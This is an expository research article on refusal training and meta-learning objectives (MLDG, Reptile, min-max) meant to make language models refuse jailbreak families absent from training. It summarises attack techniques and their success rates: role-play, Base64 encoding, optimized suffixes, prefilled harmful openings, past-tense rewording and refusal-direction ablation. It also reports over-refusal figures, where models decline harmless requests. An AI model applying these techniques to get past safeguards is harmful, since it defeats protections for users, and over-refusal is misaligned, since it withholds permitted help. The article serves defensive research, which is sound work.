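# Meta-learning objectives for making refusal training robust to jailbreak attacks

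## Refusal training and why new jailbreaks get past it

Refusal training fine-tunes a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large and varied corpus. It works well on plainly worded requests but much less well on jailbreaks, which are prompts written or optimized to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request. It is least effective against kinds of jailbreak that are missing from the training data. Meta-learning objectives are one proposed remedy. In this kind of training, an inner step temporarily changes the model or produces an attack, and an outer step then updates the model so that it still refuses.

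### How refusal training works

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a harmful request $x$ and the refusal $y$ they want in reply, often a stock sentence such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." A language model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $y_t$, given the request and the reply so far. The loss is the negative log-probability of the wanted reply, summed over its tokens and averaged over the dataset $D$. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write it as

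$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Gradient descent on this loss makes the model more likely to refuse requests in $D$. The loss has no term for requests outside $D$, so whether the model refuses those depends on how it generalizes, and developers find that out only by testing.

A model that saw nothing but refusals would soon refuse almost everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the usual form:

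$$\alpha \sum_{(x_h,\,y_r)\in D_h} \ell(x_h, y_r;\theta) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{(x_b,\,y_a)\in D_b} \ell(x_b, y_a;\theta)$$

Here $D_h$ contains harmful requests paired with refusals, $D_b$ contains harmless requests paired with answers, $\ell$ is the loss on one pair, and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) sets the balance between the two datasets. A poor balance or a poor choice of harmless data leads to over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

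Many developers add preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It takes a request with a safe response $y^s$ and a harmful response $y^h$, and compares the model with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage. Write $r(y)$ for $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. DPO minimizes

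$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y^s)}{r(y^h)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls as the safe response gains on the harmful one.

Only the gap between the two responses matters, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this makes DPO a poor fit for refusals. The gradient of the loss carries the weight

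$$\frac{r(y^h)^\beta}{r(y^s)^\beta + r(y^h)^\beta},$$

which starts at one half and shrinks towards zero once the safe response has pulled ahead. Training can therefore stall with the harmful response well suppressed and the refusal still not very likely. Nor does the loss directly penalize responses that appear in neither half of the pair, and some of those may gain probability by accident. The derivation treats a whole response as a single choice, which is a simplification, but it does point to a gap between what DPO optimizes and what a developer wants.

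### Jailbreaks and attack families

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard, which is what a user asks for, from the attack, which is how the user disguises the request. Any attack can be combined with any hazard. For example, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the mild request of asking which tools would cut down a stop sign. A user can disguise that same question in three ways.

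- **Role-play.** The user describes a character who never turns down a question and tells the model to reply as that character.
- **Encoding.** The user writes the question in Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and tells the model to decode it and answer.
- **Optimized suffix.** The user leaves the question as it is and adds a string of odd characters, which a search program has tuned until the model's reply begins with agreement.

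Each wrapper stands for an attack family, a group of jailbreaks that share a technique. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge (more often a model than a person) decides that the target model complied. An attack is "unseen" when its whole family was absent from training, because a new role-play script is a much easier test than Base64 for a model trained only on role-play attacks.

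Known families of jailbreaks still work on current open-weight models, though unevenly. Maple and colleagues tested eleven known attacks on eight of these models, using 264 harmful requests. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the smaller models, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than for the plain requests, perhaps because they had learned to recognize the attack wrappers. Since the benchmark uses only known techniques, good scores on it are weak evidence of robustness to new ones.

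### Why refusals fail to carry over

One explanation for why new jailbreaks work is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that no refusal example covered. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. For example, a large model learns during pretraining to follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety data probably contained no Base64 requests, so it answers harmful ones. Wei and colleagues used this idea and a related one to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tried, including all 32 prompts taken from the developers' own safety-testing material. They warn that scale may worsen the problem, because a larger model acquires more abilities that safety training can miss.

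The other account is about what the model learns from the examples it does see. Much of the evidence concerns the opening words of the reply. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions in one benchmark. They then forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". That opening alone cut its rate of harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1%.

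This gives training an easy way out. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor stays at one. An attacker who gets past the first token then meets no resistance. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the start of a harmful answer into the chat model's reply. Five such tokens brought the attack success rate to 42.1%, and forty brought it to 57.0%. Wei and colleagues had exploited the same weakness from the user's side by telling the model to open with a phrase like "Absolutely! Here's", after which a refusal would be very unusual. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!", the attack stopped working.

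Different training data can fix part of this problem. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The attack success rate with five forced tokens dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of optimized suffixes, which the new examples did not contain, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark, so some of the gain carried over to another kind of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO still suppresses harmful text only weakly beyond the opening, and that a staged training schedule increases the suppression between tokens 20 and 100 by a factor of 2.7.

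Surface cues in the request also affect refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on refusals in the usual format, a stock apology followed by a reason. The model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house, and it complied with only 39% of a test set of harmless requests with alarming wording. Removing the apology and keeping the reason raised compliance to 71%. The average attack success rate on four jailbreak benchmarks fell only from 21% to 20%, so the stock apology seems to explain false refusals better than it explains missed attacks.

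Xue and colleagues traced the same problem to the harmless parts of harmful requests. They removed the harmful intent from the training requests and kept the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.63% of these cleaned requests before refusal training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Adding general harmless data to the training reduced this only to 71.37%. Harmless data that closely matched the harmful data fixed the problem. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.75% with about 22,000 general examples to 0.99% with 248 matched ones, although attack success on one benchmark rose from 1.36% to 7.95%.

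Refusal seems to depend on a simple mechanism inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in a model's activation space by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. In all 13 open chat models they studied, erasing that direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones (one declined to list the health benefits of yoga). *HARC* (2026) reports that in some layers this refusal direction separates from the direction that represents harmfulness. A jailbreak might therefore suppress refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful.

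### The past-tense experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* with a simple attack that needs no code or search program. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark as questions about the past, changing "How to make" to "How did people make". They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if any of them drew an unsafe answer. Three judges scored the replies: GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule that looks for refusal phrases.

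| Model | Direct → past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Direct → past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% → 27% | 0% → 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% → 53% | 0% → 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% → 74% | 0% → 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% → 74% | 0% → 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% → 82% | 5% → 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% → 83% | 1% → 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% → 88% | 1% → 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% → 98% | 21% → 56% |
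| o1-mini | 3% → 84% | 3% → 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% → 78% | 2% → 50% |

The size of the effect depends on the judge, but the figures in both columns rise for every model. Allowing 20 tries makes the attack look stronger, but a single rewording already succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well (61% on GPT-4o after 20 tries, and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The two o1 models, which reason before they answer, tended to give less specific answers when they complied.

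Training a model against one kind of jailbreak does not necessarily protect it from another. R2D2's developers trained it against optimized suffixes, but rewriting requests in the past tense succeeded more often on it than on any other model in the table, according to the GPT-4 judge. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. Suffixes optimized on another model worked on it only 1% of the time, while changing the tense worked on most requests.

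Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix and ordinary conversations the rest, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 30% refusals, over-refusal reached 61%. With 2%, the smallest share tested, attack success was still 24% and over-refusal was 6%. The model therefore learned to refuse past-tense requests on new topics, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the training to work against a different attack family.

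Refusals learned in English often carry over to other languages, but they carry over less well to the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea in two languages in much the same way but has to keep past and present apart. Park, Park and Kang (2025) found some support for this in *ASGuard*. In the four open models they tested, the past-tense attack succeeded 28% to 51% of the time. Switching off the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that were active mainly when the attack succeeded lowered that rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Fine-tuning on a mix with 30% refusals cut it to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but refusals on a hard set of harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 80.3%. *PAST2HARM* (2026) extends the past-tense finding to models that generate images as well as text.

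More refusal data can make a model more resistant to one kind of jailbreak and less resistant to another. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama-3.1 base models on plain harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested them on attacks that the training data did not contain. With 5,000 harmful examples, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 3.5% of direct requests, 50% of requests written in the past tense and 92% of requests that came with persuasive arguments. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 800 to 5,000 had lowered the past-tense rate from 66% to 50% but raised the rate for role-play-style jailbreaks from 31.5% to 45.5%.

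However, the same model could often refuse. When Wang and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per prompt and kept the best, attack success fell by 60% on average. Picking the best of many answers can only lower the rate, but a fall that large suggests the model had the relevant knowledge and used it unreliably. Training it to reason about safety before answering lowered the past-tense rate to 17% and the persuasion rate to 44% without examples of either attack, so what a model learns from a fixed set of harmful requests can evidently be made to generalize further.

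Wang and colleagues describe the problem with an informal bound from the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

The error on new attacks is at most the sum of the error on the training data, a distance between the training requests and the new attacks, and a remainder $\lambda$ that training cannot remove. Ordinary refusal training reduces the first term. Adding past-tense examples brings past-tense requests into the training data but may not help against the next jailbreak. However, the distance is measured between the model's internal representations, which training shapes, so training can change the distance too. Can developers train a model for how well its refusals carry over to attacks absent from its training data, as well as for how well it fits known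 attacks?

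## The two-level objective and its gradient

To train a model to refuse attacks it wasn't trained on, a developer needs a loss that measures how well it does so. Developers usually split the known attacks into two groups, temporarily update the model with a training step on one group, and compute the loss from how well the updated model refuses the other. This kind of objective comes from research on image recognition and simulated robots, where the goal was slightly different in a way that matters for refusals.

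### From MAML to MLDG

The best-known objective of this kind is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Their problem was few-shot learning, in which a model has to pick up a new task from a handful of examples, such as telling five kinds of object apart after seeing one labelled picture of each. MAML searches for starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps on those examples give a good result. Write $w$ for the weights ($\theta$ in the formulas above), $L_i$ for the loss on task $i$, and $a$ for the size of the inner step. The objective is

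$$\min_w \sum_i L_i\big(w - a\nabla L_i(w)\big).$$

The inner and outer losses use different examples of the same task, so the outer loss measures what the model learned from the inner examples rather than what it memorized. On one image benchmark with five classes to choose from, a network with MAML's starting weights classified 48.7% of images correctly after fine-tuning on one labelled image per class, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same images.

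Refusal training poses a different problem, because the model gets no labelled examples of a new jailbreak before a user sends it. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) describes a matching setting, called domain generalization. A model trains on several "domains", each with its own statistics, and then has to work on a new domain from which it has seen no examples. For instance, it trains on photos, paintings and cartoons and is then tested on sketches. In refusal training, the attack families are natural domains.

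Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generalize*, adapted MAML to this setting and called the result meta-learning domain generalization (MLDG). It minimizes

$$J(w) = L_S(w) + b\,L_T\big(w - a\nabla L_S(w)\big),$$

where $S$ is the inner data, $T$ is the outer data and $b$ sets the weight of the outer loss. MLDG departs from MAML in two ways. $S$ and $T$ come from different domains, so the outer loss measures transfer across domains, where MAML's measures learning within one task. The objective also includes $L_S(w)$, the loss of the model before any temporary step. The hope is that the gap between $S$ and $T$ resembles the gap between all the training data and whatever comes later. If tomorrow's jailbreaks differ from today's in some way that today's do not differ from each other, practice on the known gaps may not help.

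### The training loop with refusal losses

For refusals, $L_S$ and $L_T$ are both the mixed loss from ordinary refusal training. For example, $S$ might contain role-play attacks and $T$ might contain requests in Base64.

1. Draw a batch from $S$: harmful role-play requests with refusals, and harmless role-play requests with answers.
2. Compute the loss $L_S(w)$ and its gradient $g_S(w) = \nabla L_S(w)$.
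3. Form temporary weights $w' = w - a\,g_S(w)$. This is the inner step.
4. Draw a batch from $T$: harmful Base64 requests with refusals, and harmless Base64 requests with answers.
5. Run the temporary model on that batch and compute $L_T(w')$.
6. Compute the gradient of $L_S(w) + b\,L_T(w')$ with respect to $w$, the weights from before the inner step. The part that comes from $L_T(w')$ is the meta-gradient.
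7. Subtract $c$ times the total gradient from $w$, where $c$ is the outer learning rate. This is the outer step. Discard $w'$ and start again, usually with a new division of the attack families.

After the last round the developer releases $w$. Nobody ever uses the temporary weights outside training.

Both $S$ and $T$ need harmless requests. If they contained only harmful ones, a step on role-play refusals would lower the loss on Base64 refusals by making the model refuse more of everything, which would look like good transfer in the outer loss. When $T$ includes harmless Base64 requests, refusing more of everything raises the loss on those requests.

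### The meta-gradient

Line 6 is the only line that differs much from ordinary training. The temporary weights $w' = w - a\,g_S(w)$ depend on $w$ both directly and through the gradient $g_S(w)$, which would have been different at different starting weights. Differentiating $w'$ with respect to $w$ gives

$$\frac{\partial w'}{\partial w} = I - a\,H_S(w),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_S$ is the Hessian of $L_S$, the matrix of its second derivatives. Entry $(i,j)$ of the Hessian is the rate at which the gradient for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. By the chain rule,

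$$\nabla J(w) = g_S(w) + b\,\big(I - a\,H_S(w)\big)\,g_T(w'),$$

with $g_T = \nabla L_T$. (The Hessian is symmetric, so its transpose makes no difference.) Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020) give the same expression with $b = 1$ in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, where they trained a system to turn questions into database queries.

The factor $g_T(w')$ is the gradient of the outer loss at the temporary weights. The correction $-a\,H_S(w)\,g_T(w')$ accounts for the fact that a change in $w$ would also have changed the inner step. With several inner steps the factors multiply. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write the outer part for $k$ steps as a product of this form:

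$$(I - aH_1)(I - aH_2)\cdots(I - aH_k)\;g_T(w_k).$$

Here $H_j$ is the Hessian of the $j$-th inner loss at the weights where that step began, and $w_k$ is the end point.

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. However, the formula needs only the Hessian multiplied by one vector, $v = g_T(w')$. Software can compute this product by holding $v$ fixed and differentiating the single number $g_S(w)\cdot v$, since

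$$H_S(w)\,v = \nabla_w\big(g_S(w)\cdot v\big).$$

This takes roughly one extra trip through the network and back, plus the memory to differentiate through a gradient.

First-order MLDG reduces computation by ignoring the correction. It treats $g_S$ as a constant in line 6, so the factor $I - aH_S$ becomes $I$ and the total gradient becomes $g_S(w) + b\,g_T(w')$. It still evaluates the outer gradient at the temporary weights $w'$, so that gradient retains some information about the inner step.

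### What the objective rewards

A Taylor expansion shows how MLDG differs from training on both datasets together. For a small inner step,

$$L_T\big(w - a\,g_S(w)\big) \approx L_T(w) - a\;g_S(w)\cdot g_T(w),$$

so the whole objective is approximately

$$J(w) \approx L_S(w) + b\,L_T(w) - ab\;g_S(w)\cdot g_T(w).$$

The first two terms are single-level training on pooled data, with weight $b$ on $T$. The third, which pooled training lacks, contains the dot product $g_S \cdot g_T$. This is positive when a step that improves refusals on $S$ also improves them on $T$, and negative when the step makes them worse on $T$. Because the dot product is subtracted, minimizing the objective favors parameters at which the two gradients agree. Li and colleagues argue that pooled training can reduce whichever domain's loss is easier to reduce, while the extra term favors updates that reduce both losses together.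 Ideally, the gradients from role-play and Base64 prompts would agree because refusing either kind relies on recognizing the harmful request underneath the disguise.

The dot product of the two gradients can also be large for a less useful reason. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it can be large because the model does badly on both datasets and both gradients are long. Li and colleagues also tried a variant that divides by the lengths and rewards only the cosine. Another variant penalizes the squared length of the outer gradient after the inner step, on the grounds that a model that has learned something general should need no further correction on $T$.

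The approximation also makes clear what the first-order version loses. The gradient of the dot product has two parts:

$$\nabla\big(g_S\cdot g_T\big) = H_S\,g_T + H_T\,g_S.$$

Full MLDG includes both terms. First-order MLDG includes only $H_T\,g_S$, which comes from evaluating the outer gradient at $w'$, since $g_T(w') \approx g_T(w) - a\,H_T\,g_S$. Nichol and colleagues show that the two terms are equal on average when the two batches come from the same distribution, so first-order MAML keeps half of the effect. The same argument applies to MLDG if the two attack families in each pair take each role equally often. If $S$ and $T$ are fixed, the term that first-order MLDG keeps may not resemble the one it drops.

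How much MLDG differs from pooled training depends on the size of the inner step. Developers often fine-tune language models with learning rates around $10^{-5}$. If both gradients have length 1 and $a = 10^{-5}$, a plain gradient step changes the outer loss by at most about 0.00001, so MLDG is almost the same as pooled training. A noticeable effect requires a larger inner step or many of them. In *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*, Qin, Lee and Tu (2026) trained detectors of fake speech with each type of attack as a domain and used an inner step size of $10^{-3}$, a thousand times their outer learning rate. But the Taylor form holds only while the inner movement is small, so a developer who makes the inner step large enough to matter can no longer be sure that gradient agreement describes what the training does.

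### A worked example

A model with two weights is enough to compare the updates by hand. Suppose the model gives each request a refusal score and should give every harmful request a score of 1. The weight $p$ multiplies a cue from a familiar wrapper, such as the phrase "stay in character", and $q$ multiplies a signal of harmful intent. Requests in $S$ carry the wrapper cue at strength 2 and harmful intent at strength 1, so they score $2p + q$. Requests in $T$ use some other disguise to which $p$ does not respond, so they score $q$. With squared error, the losses are

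$$L_S = \tfrac12(2p+q-1)^2, \qquad L_T = \tfrac12(q-1)^2.$$

Start at $(p,q) = (0,0)$ with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. Both scores are 0, an error of $-1$, so the gradients are

$$g_S = (-2,-1), \qquad g_T = (0,-1).$$

Pooled training adds them to get $(-2,-2)$. For MLDG, the inner step moves the weights to

$$w' = (0,0) - 0.1\,(-2,-1) = (0.2,\;0.1).$$

At these weights the error on $T$ is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$, so $g_T(w') = (0,-0.9)$. First-order MLDG adds this to $g_S$ and gets $(-2,-1.9)$. The full version needs the Hessian of $L_S$, which is the same everywhere:

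$$H_S = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.1\,H_S)\begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.18\\-0.81\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $g_S$ gives $(-1.82,-1.81)$. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative entry means that the weight goes up.

| Objective | Gradient for $(p, q)$ | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | $(-2,\,-2)$ | raises both equally |
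| First-order MLDG | $(-2,\,-1.9)$ | raises the wrapper cue slightly more |
| Full MLDG | $(-1.82,\,-1.81)$ | raises both almost equally |
| Outer term alone, full gradient | $(0.18,\,-0.81)$ | lowers the wrapper cue, raises intent |

In this example, full MLDG raises the wrapper cue about as fast as it raises intent, so it does not automatically favor the intent signal. Mostly it moves more slowly than pooled training, because of the length problem described above. The dot product of the gradients is $(2p+q-1)(q-1)$, the product of the two errors, so rewarding it works against reducing them. The cosine variant does no better here. The gradient on $S$ always lies along $(2,1)$ and the one on $T$ along $(0,1)$, so while the errors keep their signs, the cosine stays at about 0.45 and adds nothing to the pooled gradient. In a deep network, the gradient directions change with the weights, so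 the agreement term can have more effect.

Giving $T$ more weight shifts the balance towards intent, but this works without an inner step too. With $b = 2$, full MLDG gives $(-1.64,-2.62)$ and pooled training gives $(-2,-3)$. Both objectives have their only minimum at $p = 0$, $q = 1$, where the model relies entirely on intent, because no other pair of weights fits both datasets. If the pooled data already rule out the wrapper cue, the second level can change the path training takes but not the minimum it approaches. It has more room to help when many solutions fit the training data, as in a large network, or when training stops early.

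In the example, the first-order version omits the term $-a\,H_S\,g_T(w') = (0.18, 0.09)$, which contains the whole effect on the wrapper cue. Swapping the roles of $S$ and $T$ restores some of that effect. Averaged over the two arrangements, the first-order gradient is $(-1.9,-1.9)$ and the full gradient is $(-1.81,-1.81)$. First-order MLDG therefore departs from pooled training about half as far as full MLDG does, which is expected from Nichol and colleagues' result.

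### Adapted weights and deployed weights

In the last row of the table, training on the outer term alone lowers $p$, even though the outer loss does not depend on $p$ after the inner step. This happens because the inner step supplies the wrapper cue anyway, raising $p$ by 0.2 and $q$ by 0.1. Starting with a lower $p$ increases the error on $S$, which makes the inner step larger, raises $q$ further and so lowers the outer loss.

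Gradient descent on the outer term alone, run to convergence, gives a model that works only after adaptation. It stops at about $p = -0.21$, $q = 0.95$. One inner step from there brings $q$ to exactly 1 and the outer loss to zero, but without that step, requests with the familiar wrapper score only 0.53. Other solutions are worse. For example, the outer loss is also zero at $p = -4.5$, $q = 0$, where the model's score before the inner step does not depend on harmful intent at all.

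MAML trains on an outer term of this kind, though with the same task on both levels. It optimizes performance after adaptation, which is correct in its setting because its users will adapt the model. Nichol and colleagues illustrate this with networks that learn sine waves from ten sampled points. Before adaptation, the network trained with MAML outputs roughly zero for every input. After 32 gradient steps on the ten points, it follows the curve closely. A chatbot with weights like those before adaptation would be useless for refusing jailbreaks, because a deployed model has to refuse a new jailbreak without first taking an inner step on example refusals.

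MLDG fixes part of this mismatch. Its $L_S(w)$ term applies to the deployed weights, but it still measures performance on $T$ only at $w'$. One can split the outer loss into two pieces:

$$L_T(w') = L_T(w) - \big[L_T(w) - L_T(w')\big].$$

The first term measures how badly the deployed model does on $T$, and the bracketed term measures how much the inner step helps. Training can lower the outer loss by improving the deployed model or by making the inner step more helpful, but only improving the deployed model benefits the user. This problem should fade during training, because once the model fits $S$ well, $g_S$ is close to zero and $w'$ is nearly $w$. A developer who wants more assurance could add $L_T(w)$ to the objective, which would require another gradient computation in each round.

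A MAML-style objective is a good match for language models that adapt while in use. The models in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keep updating the last quarter of their layers on their input text, and training optimizes their starting weights for the loss after those updates. Using the same method for refusals would let an attacker choose the data for the inner step, because the text would come from the user.

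### What each update costs

A common training setup stores about 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weight itself, its gradient, a higher-precision copy of the weight and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer needs. For a model with 8 billion weights, that comes to about 128 GB before counting activations, the intermediate values saved during the forward pass to compute gradients in the backward pass.

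First-order MLDG adds little to this. It computes one gradient on $S$ and one on $T$, and pooled training on the same examples computes the same number of gradients. Unlike pooled training, it must finish the inner step before computing the gradient on $T$, and it must keep a second copy of the weights in memory, which takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Qin and colleagues count two gradient evaluations per update for first-order MLDG and one for pooled training, but their pooled update uses only one batch.

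Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler again. It trains on a task for $k$ ordinary steps, from $w$ to $w_k$, and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the end point:

$$w \leftarrow w + \epsilon\,(w_k - w).$$

Reptile never differentiates through the inner steps and does not need separate inner and outer data, which saves time and memory (*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, 2020). With one inner step ($k = 1$), it is exactly gradient descent on the pooled loss, so all of its extra effect comes from taking more than one step before updating the starting weights.

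A Reptile-style version of MLDG exists too. In *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) visit all the training domains in random order, take one step on each, and then move the starting weights part of the way to the end point. They found that this performed about as well as a slower version that differentiates through the whole sequence. For two domains and equal step sizes, the total movement divided by $a$ is

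$$g_S(w) + g_T(w'),$$

which is exactly first-order MLDG with $b = 1$. And if the weights move all the way to the end point ($\epsilon = 1$), the procedure is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches that each contain a single attack family. The cheap versions are thus closer to single-level training than their names suggest. A fair test of them should include a baseline that groups its batches in the same way.

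| Update | Gradient computations in one round | Memory beyond ordinary training (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | $S$ and $T$, both at $w$ | none |
| Reptile-style, one step per dataset | $S$ at $w$, then $T$ at $w'$ | about 16 GB for a second copy of the weights |
| First-order MLDG | $S$ at $w$, then $T$ at $w'$ | about 16 GB for a second copy of the weights |
| Full MLDG | the same two, plus a Hessian-vector product | the second copy, plus what is needed to differentiate through the inner step |

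Full MLDG needs a lot of memory because of the entry in that last cell. A simple implementation stores the activations, weights and optimizer state of every inner step until the outer gradient is computed. Checkpointing, the standard remedy, stores only the weights and optimizer state and recomputes the activations during the backward pass. Even then, 64 inner steps on an 8-billion-weight model would require 64 copies of the weights in memory, about a terabyte.

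Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reduced the memory needed for activations without approximating the gradient. Standard software computes the Hessian-vector product by running backward differentiation twice, which also requires storing activations for the inner backward pass. Because the Hessian is symmetric, they could replace one of the two runs with forward differentiation, which does not need those stored values. In a sweep over language models with 57 to 306 million weights, activation memory fell by about 75% or more in 80% of the configurations, and the median training step took 12% less time. On models of up to 16 billion weights, the reduction reached a factor of 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on Google's TPU chips. However, the standard method needs more than ten times the available memory above 1 billion weights, so exact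 meta-gradients still need a lot of memory at that size after a tenfold reduction. The weights and optimizer state of each inner step must also still be stored.

Second derivatives can also slow training, because the fastest code for large models often does not support them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* reports that its models, of up to 3 billion weights, could not use FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, and that training at a context of 8,000 tokens was 3.4 times slower than for a standard model.

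The exact gradient includes second derivatives, but leaving them out hardly changed accuracy in Finn and colleagues' image experiments and made computation about 33% faster. Accuracy went from 48.7% to 48.1% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 63.2% with five. They suggest that networks of the type they used are nearly linear over small regions, so the second derivatives are close to zero. That explanation may not hold for large language models, which have attention layers and smoother activation functions.

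In practice, memory limits usually determine how the gradient is computed. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used first-order gradients to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight GPUs with 80 GB each, with 64 inner steps per round. Even with this setup, they had to save memory by moving the outer optimizer's state to ordinary computer memory during the inner steps and adding up the outer gradients one at a time, so that they didn't hold many computations open at once. They also measured the outer loss at several points along one inner run, for example every fourth step, instead of starting a new run for each measurement.

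Low-rank adapters greatly reduce these memory requirements. An adapter freezes a large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. With rank-16 adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 has about 42 million trainable weights, 0.5% of the total. Gradients and optimizer state shrink from over 100 GB to under 1 GB, the second copy of the weights takes less than 0.1 GB, and storing 64 inner steps takes about 5 GB.

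The frozen weights still occupy 16 GB, and activation memory shrinks much less. Gradients must be backpropagated through the large frozen layers to reach the adapters below them, and full MLDG must differentiate through that backward pass again. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* reports the same problem with small trainable modules in every layer of a 760-million-weight model. Training larger modules in only the last quarter of the layers gave five times as much adaptable memory and halved the time the model took to process text. Adapters for refusals could also sit in the last layers, if refusals formed there are good enough. Adapters also limit the dot product to the adapter weights, where gradients may agree even though they conflict in the rest of the network.

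### What an inner step can do

In MLDG, the inner step trains the model on other refusal data. It updates the weights to reduce a loss that the developer also wants to be low, and the outer loss measures whether the improvement generalizes. Other two-level methods keep the form of this objective but use the inner step for a different purpose, so much of the analysis above does not apply to them.

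One alternative is to search for an attack. The weights stay fixed during the inner step, and what changes is an attack $\delta$, which could be a suffix added to a prompt or a disturbance inside the network. The search raises the refusal loss as far as it can, and the outer step lowers it again:

$$\min_w \max_\delta L(w, \delta).$$

This is min-max training, and its gradient is simpler than MLDG's. If the search finds the single worst attack $\delta^*$, the developer can treat that attack as fixed and use $\nabla_w L(w,\delta^*)$, with no Hessian factor. A tiny change in $w$ would shift the worst attack slightly, but the loss is flat with respect to the attack at its peak, so the shift does not affect the gradient. Real searches stop short of the worst attack, and the quality of the search is usually what limits these methods. Min-max training also attacks the same weights that the developer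 releases.

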